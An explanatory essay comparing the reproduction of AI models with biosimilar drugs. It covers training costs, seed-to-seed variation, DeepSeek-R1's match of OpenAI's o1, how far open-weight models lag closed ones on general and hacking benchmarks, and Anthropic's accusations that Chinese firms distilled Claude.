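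Outsiders with less money can repeat parts of the work. By the same arithmetic, the main stage for the 7-billion-parameter model would cost around $430,000. The institute published a sample of 150 billion tokens for cheaper experiments. Training the smaller model on that sample would take an eight-chip server about four weeks and cost about $11,000. Researchers can also use the checkpoints to skip the expensive early stages, for example by starting from the finished base model and repeating only the last nine days.

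The $2.75 million doesn't include the cost of developing the recipe. The institute worked it out on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to the larger one with little change. An outsider can use that research for free, as a generic company can rely on the brand's clinical trials. But anyone who only wants the model can download it, so there is little reason to pay to repeat the full training run except to change something early in the process and see what happens.

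Following a public recipe also reproduces only what its developer achieved. OLMo 3 performed nearly as well as Qwen 3, a Chinese open-weight model of the same size, after training on about a sixth as many tokens. But K3 has almost 90 times as many parameters as OLMo 3, and no developer of a model that large has published a complete recipe.

Complete recipes are rare even among open models, and the models most people use don't come with them. In August 2026 Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, and none included the information about training data that the definition requires. OLMo 3 was presumably not among the 16. Mozilla also mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its weights, data and training code, and Ettinger and colleagues name several other fully open models, including Stanford's Marin.

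### Why two runs never give the same weights

An outsider who repeated the OLMo 3 training run from its complete recipe would still end up with different weights, for three main reasons.

A model's weights start out as random numbers, and different starting numbers lead to different finished weights. The order of the training data also matters, because each batch of text adjusts weights that earlier batches have already changed.

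A developer can control both of these by publishing the seed, a number from which the computer generates all its "random" choices. Rounding is harder to control. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

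In a large training run, a thousand chips each calculate part of an adjustment and then combine their results in an order that can vary. The order slightly changes the result, and because each step builds on the last, the weights of two runs drift far apart after many thousands of steps. Programmers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training, and it reproduces the weights only if the copier has the same chips and software and the run restarts in the same way after every crash. So the *nanochat* page says only that results will be nearly identical when the same code runs on one chip instead of eight.

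### Fifty runs with different seeds

Models with different weights can still behave alike. To measure how much behaviour varies between training runs, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the training of Pythia, a set of small public models. They trained five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each, which made 50 models including the original runs. The code, settings and training text were the same for every run. The seed changed only the starting weights and how the text was shuffled into batches.

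Models of the same size mostly got similar scores on multiple-choice tests of science, common sense and language, but their individual answers differed much more. The researchers used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, to compare each model's answers with those of the model trained from the first seed. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5.

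For a question with four equally popular options, two models would agree a quarter of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.5 means their agreement was halfway between that and 100%, so they gave the same answer about 62% of the time. So two models with the same score could disagree on more than a third of the questions. This is partly because small models get many questions wrong, and each question has several wrong options to choose from. Larger models that answer most questions correctly would have to agree more often.

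Two of the 50 models, both among the ten with 410 million parameters, suddenly got worse at predicting their training text partway through training. They finished with scores more than two standard deviations below the average for their size on at least one test. Statistics calculated from the weights started to look unusual long before the scores dropped, but they predicted the final scores reliably only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late to save much money.

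Two failures in ten runs are too few to estimate how often large runs fail. Both happened at the largest size, which might mean that bigger models are less stable, or might be chance. K3 has nearly 7,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study, and its developers presumably watched its training far more closely.

Drug makers see the same kind of variation between batches, for example in the sugars on trastuzumab. A batch outside the permitted range should never leave the factory, and an AI developer can also discard a failed run or return to an earlier checkpoint. But a drug company sells every good batch, so its patients receive slightly different mixtures over the years, while an AI developer usually picks one finished set of weights and serves copies of it to everyone.

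This makes it harder to judge a reproduction. A biosimilar maker can measure many batches of the original drug, but somebody who reproduces a large model usually has only one original to compare it with. If the two models agree on 70% of questions, nobody can say whether two runs of the developer's own recipe would have agreed on more. Finding out is expensive, since ten runs of the smaller OLMo 3 would cost more than $4 million.

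### Is a model its dataset?

Seeds and rounding are minor parts of a recipe. The most important part is the dataset, according to *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, which James Betker wrote in June 2023 after almost a year at OpenAI. Betker argued that models with enough weights and enough training on the same data end up behaving in nearly the same way, whatever their architecture, settings or optimizer. What a model does, Betker wrote, is "determined by your dataset, nothing else".

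Betker's claim is the closest AI equivalent to "the process is the product", but it is narrower. If Betker is right, most of the process doesn't matter to the finished product. A copier could use a different design and still end up with much the same model if they had the data, but would struggle without it even if they had all the code. The post gives no measurements and relies on Betker's experience of training many image and text models, which outsiders can't check.

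Some evidence supports Betker's view. Switching to ClimbMix shortened nanochat's training by more than a quarter, with no comparable change to the rest of the recipe. The small GPT-2 that suzyahyah trained on imitation data matched the original on one test but not on others, as one would expect if the data shaped its abilities. Other differences in training could also explain that result.

Thomas writes that training the same small models on 3.2 billion tokens of questions and answers instead of web pages would use no more computing and would probably make them far better at following instructions. But generating that much text with one of OpenAI's models would cost about $144,000, which is far more than the training run itself and more than three times the estimated cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019.

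The behaviour of AI companies also fits the claim. The developers that Mozilla checked released weights that were very expensive to produce but kept their data private. They may regard the data as their most valuable secret, but they could also be worried about lawsuits over copyrighted text.

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun cut the training time by a factor of 31 without changing the data, which seems at first to be evidence against Betker. Betker would answer that better methods only get the model to the same result sooner. That is a fair reply, but a copier has to pay for the training. Few developers can afford to train until the methods stop mattering, so at any realistic budget the methods still affect how good the model is.

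Gundlach was at first somewhat sympathetic to the idea that most progress comes from data, but became less so after studying the GPT-2 reproductions. OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more cheaply by collecting more text of the same quality and repeating it less. Gundlach also suspects that FineWeb-Edu does well on HellaSwag partly because its pages resemble the test's passages. If so, some of the apparent gain from better data is specific to that benchmark.

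In PolyPythias, models trained on the same data with different seeds got similar scores, roughly as Betker predicts. But they also shared a design, so the experiment can't show that the data was responsible. The models still disagreed on many individual questions, and two failed outright. Betker could object that such small models don't have "enough weights", but he doesn't say how many would be enough, which makes the claim hard to test.

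Reinforcement learning is even harder to reconcile with Betker's claim. The developer supplies problems and a way of grading answers, and most of the text the model learns from is its own attempts at those problems. The Allen Institute improved OLMo 3 by letting the same run continue for three more weeks. Betker's claim can cover this only if "dataset" includes the grading and everything the model writes during reinforcement learning, which makes the word mean much the same as "process".

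## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, matching a model whose recipe is secret

Anyone with enough chips can follow the recipe for OLMo 3, but the leading companies keep theirs private. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and released neither its weights nor its training method. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download, which scored about as well as o1 on many of the same tests.

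### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

Before o1 answers a question, it writes out its intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the model's skill to large-scale reinforcement learning, and reports that its scores rose steadily with more of this training and also rose when it had more time to think about each question. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the practice problems, the grading method or the amount of computing it used.

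OpenAI also hid the chains of thought from users, who saw only a summary written by the model. It wanted to be able to monitor the unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation, and it also listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons. A rival that could read the full reasoning could train on it. The announcement did include a few complete chains of thought.

Rivals therefore learned what kind of process OpenAI had used but not the conditions under which it ran. Companies copying Lovenox had been in much the same position. OpenAI's rivals also had its published scores as a target, and they knew it could be reached.

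### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that is simple in outline. Training started from the base version of DeepSeek's V3, a model with 671 billion parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. At each step the model received 32 questions, mostly in mathematics, coding and logic, and wrote 16 attempts at each. A program checked the final answers or ran the code against test cases. Each attempt earned one reward for being correct and another for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer, but the reasoning itself was not graded.

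The algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. It subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, while limiting how much the model can change in one step. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

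DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work, although DeepSeek had not shown it how.

This first version, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese, produced reasoning that was hard to read, and followed only 47% of the prompts in an instruction-following test. To make R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, more reinforcement learning, a round of training on ordinary tasks such as writing, and a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The instruction-following score rose to 83%, but the score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 75.8% to 71.5%.

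The two companies reported these results themselves, using one attempt per question where that applies. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released only o1-preview, an early version, to the public.

| Test | o1-preview | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 44.6% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 85.5% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1,258 | 1,673 | 2,029 |
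| GPQA (science) | 73.3% | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 92.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |

R1's lead on AIME is less than one question on a 15-question exam. The gap on Codeforces looks much larger, but each company ran its own simulated contests, and their methods may have differed. R1 appears to have matched o1 in mathematics and coding contests and fallen somewhat short in science.

### What DeepSeek inferred, invented and spent

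DeepSeek could infer from OpenAI's announcement that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, that more of it worked better, and roughly how high the scores could go. It may also have learned from the output of OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues found that the web data used to train V3 contained a significant number of answers written by those models, which they say they did not include on purpose.

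DeepSeek had to work out the rest of the recipe itself. In earlier work, its researchers had devised GRPO, which needs less computing power than the standard algorithm, PPO, because it does without a second model, usually about as large as the first, that predicts how well each attempt will turn out. They also chose to skip human demonstrations at the start, because they suspected that imitating people would limit what the model could discover. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether o1 was trained this way, so DeepSeek may have re-created OpenAI's method or found a different one that works about as well.

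R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI's announcement, but it probably took longer than that to develop. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024, less than a month before R1, and had probably begun work on V3 before anyone outside OpenAI knew about o1. The delay may also overstate how long it takes to reproduce the basic method. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports a rumour that Anthropic did so within about two weeks of the announcement, but offers no firmer evidence. The announcement is also an imperfect starting point, because OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time earlier.

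Epoch AI estimates that training R1, including its base model, took about 4 trillion trillion calculations, compared with perhaps 40 trillion trillion for o1. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. Most of R1's calculations went into the base model, and Tunguz's $6 million refers to that model's final training run. Epoch AI considers many claims about how cheap R1 was overstated.

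One reason is that a final run is only the last step. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on computing for research and development with what the final runs of their released models would have cost. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

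| Company | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments at various sizes, generating training data, and models that never came out. To estimate the cost of a final run, Denain and Wu divided the number of calculations by the chips' actual speed, which is often less than a third of their rated speed, and multiplied the resulting hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The estimates are rough, and a single MiniMax video model may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without that family of models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%.

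If DeepSeek divided its spending as these companies did, a $6 million final run would imply total computing costs of roughly $27 million to $63 million, a crude estimate that excludes salaries.

If most of the money goes on experiments to find out what works, a rival that learns the answer from the leader could skip much of that spending. Followers should then spend a larger share on final runs than leaders do. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Even MiniMax spent more than three-quarters of its computing budget on something other than final runs, so learning from others had not freed it from experimenting.

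### AlphaFold 2 and the academics who nearly matched it

Outsiders faced a similar problem with Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which in late 2020 did far better than its rivals at predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the order of its amino acids. For months they knew only the general design, for example that the program took in the sequences of related proteins and went straight from those to a structure. They did not know the detailed architecture, the measure of error that guided training, or the tricks that made the training work.

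A small team of academics nevertheless built RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to AlphaFold 2 within seven months, according to Epoch AI. On the proteins from an international prediction contest, AlphaFold 2's structures averaged 90.2% for similarity to the real ones, and RoseTTAFold's averaged 80.3%. The team trained its program for four weeks on 64 chips, using about half as much computing as AlphaFold 2 by Epoch AI's estimate. The two papers came out on the same day, 15 July 2021, so the academics had to finish their work without DeepMind's paper.

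Ten points is a real shortfall, and a biosimilar that far from its original would never reach patients. But both cases suggest that capable outsiders can get most of the way in months with a public demonstration and a few hints about the design. Both are successes, though, and nobody has counted the teams that tried to match o1 or AlphaFold 2 and gave up.

RoseTTAFold also took little computation to train. R1 took nearly 3,000 times as many calculations, and the frontier models of 2026 take far more than R1 did.

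### What a frontier run costs in 2026

The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 to show that the record cost has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. These figures cover energy and chip wear during the run, and are very uncertain. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, give the same order of magnitude for 2026, based on a consultancy's figures, and cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027.

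A developer needs a cluster of chips before it can start. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster, a normal size for this work, at $3 billion to $5 billion and its power draw at 130 to 180 megawatts. An earlier Epoch AI study attributed 29–49% of development costs to researchers, 47–67% to hardware and 2–6% to energy.

A frontier training run now costs roughly as much as an approved biosimilar of a best-selling drug, at about $332 million. The biosimilar figure includes failed projects but the training run's cost does not, so the full cost of a frontier model is several times that of the run.

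Few organisations can pay this. Woodward and Rogoyski write of a small number of firms in the United States and China, which together control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, but they do not count the firms. Ten companies had a model near the top of at least one general ranking in 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Not all of them can afford the most expensive kind of run. Z.ai's whole budget for research computing, in the year it disclosed, would barely have paid for one. Other firms, such as Microsoft and ByteDance, certainly have the money. Probably between ten and twenty firms can therefore pay, compared with the ten that developed a copy of Humira.

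The cost of matching an old model falls quickly, however. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and they estimate that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026. The cost of developing biosimilars has not fallen nearly as fast. Copiers of AI models can wait for the cost to fall, as the people who reproduced GPT-2 did, but by then the leading developers have better models.

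### Whether copied ideas can make up for a tenth of the computing

Most developers of open-weight models have much less computing power than the leading companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that clever copying probably cannot make up for a tenfold gap.

A trick that helps both labs equally leaves a tenfold gap unchanged, so a smaller lab can narrow the gap only through things that help it more than they help the leader. Epoch AI considers three of them.

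The first is inventing better methods. Scarcity may push smaller labs towards bolder ideas, and GRPO is a good example of what they can do. But testing ideas also takes computing power, and some methods work better at larger scale. The leaders can also hire the best people. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most of the major ideas, including the designs behind modern language models and the first reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

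Smaller labs can also copy the leaders' methods, as DeepSeek and the RoseTTAFold team did in part. Epoch AI accepts that this happens and can happen fast, but doubts that the effect is large enough. Even a lab that understood a new model's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the leader would keep improving during that time. The leaders also learn from their rivals by reading their papers and hiring their researchers. As a rough guide to the size of the effect, Epoch AI cites a study in which a 10% rise in the research spending of firms working on similar technology raised a company's own market value by 2% to 3%. The study measures profit rather than technical progress, so it is weak evidence about AI labs.

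Epoch AI considered the third route, training on the leaders' outputs, the most promising, and guessed that it could narrow the gap several-fold but not close it.

R1 is the obvious objection to Epoch AI's argument that smaller labs should find it hard to match a leading model with much less computing. By Epoch AI's own estimates, DeepSeek matched o1 with about a tenth of the computing. Epoch AI replies that reasoning was an unusually large breakthrough, which OpenAI made first, and that similar ones could upset its conclusion again. The objection is also weaker than it looks, because the figure for o1 is a guess and DeepSeek was matching a model that OpenAI had already finished. The argument is mainly about who can lead, and less about how far behind the followers will be.

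That distance can be roughly estimated. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and a halving of computing needs every eight months is equivalent to a gain of 2.8 times a year. Multiplied together, these give a gain of 6.8 times a year. At that rate, a lab that always spent a tenth of what the leader did and learned every new method at once would reach any given level of performance a little over 14 months after the leader.

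Open-weight models have been arriving sooner than that. Perhaps the leaders' advantage in computing for individual models is smaller than their advantage in total budgets, or training on the leaders' outputs helps a great deal. The benchmarks may also overstate how well the followers' models perform.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Several groups have measured the lag, and their methods differ enough to change the answer.

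*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before each open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as well. It compares scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026, because it matched a Claude model from the start of September. R1 was 130 days behind at release, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Among the releases Raschka lists, the lag ranged from about two months to about six.

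By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Its lag had grown by one day every day because no better open-weight model had replaced it. A lag measured at release is therefore the most flattering figure for open models. If a successor arrived 60 days after K3.1 Pro, the lag would average 94 days over that period, compared with 64 at release.

Epoch AI measures the lag the second way. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found when the best closed model had last been at the same level on Epoch AI's own index. It counted two models as level unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. The average lag was four months, but it rose to six when Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher.

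The lag seems longer for hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier model, GLM-5.2, released in June. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models in a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far there as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI is less confident in this result because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of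 long tasks.

| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, at release | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| The same index, on 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General index, daily average for January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months (6 under a stricter rule) |
| Index of cyber benchmarks, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| British government's hacking tests, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |

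The evidence on whether the lag is shrinking conflicts. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, so on its tests the gap narrowed. On Epoch AI's general index the lag grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into eras of scale, reasoning and work as agents, and find that open models caught up with the closed model that opened each era in half the time it took in the era before. That trend rests on three points and depends on which models and benchmarks represent each era. It also measures how quickly open models catch up with the first model of an era, which is easier than keeping up with the latest one.

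### What the benchmarks miss

Epoch AI thinks its estimate of the lag is probably too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. The leading companies also sometimes hold back their best models, and measuring the lag from release dates leaves out the time when only the company had the model.

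The number of months also doesn't measure the size of the gap in capability. GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind on AISI's tests, but CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, still judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. These findings can both be right, because closed models improved unusually fast during those months. AISI measured some of its largest jumps in April 2026, and warned that its results did not show whether open models would repeat them as quickly.

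Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, still trailed the best closed models at cyberattacks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint test by AISI and CAISI in which models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. But it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network, K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results. Even so, K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index.

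R1 was about as good as o1 on the exams in the table above, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it could not use tools such as search engines, produced structured output poorly, and was hardly better than V3 at software engineering. It improved little at software engineering because reinforcement learning depends on fast checking, and tests of large programs took too long. Examples in the prompt, which usually help a model, consistently made R1 worse. These faults partly explain why hardly anyone used R1 for valuable work despite its scores.

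### Lags and drug development times

These lags aren't quite comparable to the time it takes to copy a drug, because matching what a model can do is easier than reproducing the model. R1 was better than o1 at some things and worse at others, and either kind of difference could keep a biosimilar from being approved. No regulator required DeepSeek to prove even that R1 matched o1's abilities.

A biosimilar takes seven to eight years to develop by one common estimate, while open-weight models have matched closed ones in about two to six months, 14 to 48 times faster. The laboratory stage, which leaves out the studies in people, is a fairer comparison. For a best-selling biologic, that stage takes a little over three years, roughly 7 to 20 times as long as open-weight models took. Even this comparison overstates the difference, because Moonshot and DeepSeek had probably started on their next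 models before the closed ones they matched came out.

Relative to how long the original stays ahead, copiers of AI models are slower than copiers of Humira. Humira faced no biosimilars on the American market for 20 years. Developing one took seven or eight years, well under half that time, so copiers could start late and still be ready in time, and several were. On Epoch AI's index, the top score passed to a new AI model five times between 18 November 2025 and 23 April 2026, so each leader lasted 31 days on average, though some of the leads were smaller than the margin of error. The copiers' average lag of four months is about four times as long as the average leader's stay at the top.

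The relative measure matters more to a company selling a closed model, because by the time a free rival has caught up, the company usually has something better to sell. This is one reason the leaders can still charge high prices. A government worried about hacking has to measure the gap in calendar time, because a model's dangerous skills are no safer once better models exist. On AISI's figures, defenders have roughly four to seven months to prepare.

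## Distillation from Claude, copying a model through its answers

A company copying an antibody buys the original, measures it, and builds its own process for making a matching product. The closest counterpart in AI is distillation. The distiller has neither the teacher model's weights nor its training recipe, but it can collect the teacher's answers in bulk and use them to improve a model it has built.

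Repeating a model's original training run is less like making a biosimilar than distillation is. An outsider who reran OLMo 3's training would have far more to work from than any company copying Humira had, and would be more like Genzyme growing its own cells in larger tanks.

### What the student sees

Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper* traces the method to a 2015 paper by three Google researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted to pack the knowledge of several models into one smaller model. At the time, a model that mistook a dog for a fox got the same penalty in training as one that mistook it for a pizza. The researchers instead trained the smaller model, called the student, on its teacher's probabilities for every possible answer. One teacher gave a picture a 30% chance of showing a dog, 20% a cat, 5% a cow and 0.5% a car. The student can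 learn from these numbers that dogs look more like cats than like cars, which it couldn't learn from the label "dog" alone.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. A student trained on the teacher's full list of probabilities minimizes −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log *q<sub>i</sub>*, where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the teacher's probability for token i and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the student's. This is smallest when the two models give every token the same probability. A student trained only on the teacher's text has just the one token the teacher picked at each step, and minimizes −log *q* for that token.

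If the teacher picks tokens according to its own probabilities, the two penalties have the same average over many samples. Training on text therefore moves the student towards the same target, but much more slowly, because a token with a probability of 0.5% appears only about once in 200 samples, while the full list gives its probability immediately.

Outsiders can normally train only on a closed model's text, because developers don't show customers its full output probabilities. For this reason, Nathan Lambert, who worked on OLMo 3, prefers the term "training on synthetic data" in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Developers of reasoning models also hide most of the chain of thought, as OpenAI did with o1, so the copier sees the answer but little of the reasoning behind it.

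### Where the comparison with biosimilars holds

The first step is nearly the same. A biosimilar maker buys many batches of the original, and a distiller collects many answers.

The second step differs because the teacher's answers are both the target and the training material. It is as if a company could feed Humira to its cells and the cells would start producing something similar.

A distiller still needs its own process, however. It must start with a capable model, and Lambert argues that it also needs its own reinforcement learning. In that training, the student has to learn from its own attempts at a problem instead of another model's, and generating its attempts takes most of the computing.

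A distiller can also check its progress by having the teacher model grade the student's answers, much as biosimilar makers test their product against the original drug.

The comparison is weakest in what the finished copy has to match. A biosimilar has to match its original on every quality attribute that matters, while a distiller can copy only the capabilities it wants. DSHR's Blog's *Distilling The Moat* (2026) points out that the Chinese companies accused of distillation already had models and needed only the capabilities that theirs lacked.

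### The accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three companies generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once.

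DeepSeek's share was small, at just over 150,000 exchanges. It had Claude grade answers against a written standard, and those grades could serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. Moonshot and MiniMax focused on coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In September, Anthropic made much larger claims in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February. The table's rows cover different periods, so they don't show who distilled most per day.

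| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
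| SenseTime | | no figure |

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as the work of their own models. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept some of the exchanges for training. A drug company would be doing much the same if it sold the original drug under its own label and kept some samples for its laboratory.

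Anthropic based its case on records that outsiders can't examine, such as account metadata matched to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also competes with these companies, and it used the February post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Anthropic's claims have some outside support. OpenAI made a similar allegation against Moonshot at the end of September, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output to train Chinese ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). These documents are better evidence that the practice is common than that any one company ran a covert campaign.

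American agencies have gone further than Anthropic. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' model development. Parts of this account are hard to accept as written. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also report that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only five weeks before Moonshot released K3, so any such data must have come late in K3's training.

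### The replies

The companies have said little. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-owned Global Times. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported on 20 July that the Chinese firms had not yet responded to the American accusations.

China's Ministry of Commerce responded on behalf of the accused companies on 27 July, saying that the accusations lacked evidence and had no legal basis (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It also said that many American companies had distilled from Chinese models, and called the American position a double standard. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that in September the ministry threatened countermeasures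 if the United States acted against Chinese companies on these grounds.

The charge of a double standard has some force. According to DSHR's Blog, Elon Musk testified in a California court that his company xAI had "partly" used distillation from OpenAI's models to train its own. But even if the practice is common, that doesn't settle whether a company used fake accounts and stolen credentials, which the ministry did not address.

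Some independent researchers were also sceptical. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that they saw no evidence for the claims about K3, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. They spoke in July, before Anthropic and the American agencies published their accounts in September.

### How much of the teacher's skill transfers

The clearest public results on distillation come from DeepSeek, which trained several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on answers from its own model, R1. Epoch AI compares their scores with R1's. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

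| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's score on MATH but did little better than guessing on GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. One explanation is that a small model can learn problem-solving methods but can't store all the scientific facts. Part of the students' scores also comes from Qwen2.5, which was already competent before it was trained on R1's answers.

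DeepSeek trained the students on only about 800,000 examples averaging around 5,000 tokens. That makes 4 billion tokens in all, or roughly one for every 3,700 in the text that trained R1's base model. Epoch AI describes the students as having access to R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on written answers. If the paper is right, text alone can transfer a lot. But the text included R1's complete reasoning, which someone distilling a closed model usually can't get.

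According to Quanta Magazine, a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley also used distillation to train a reasoning model for less than $450, with results similar to those of a much larger open model. Like DeepSeek's student models, it was built on a model that someone else had already paid to train.

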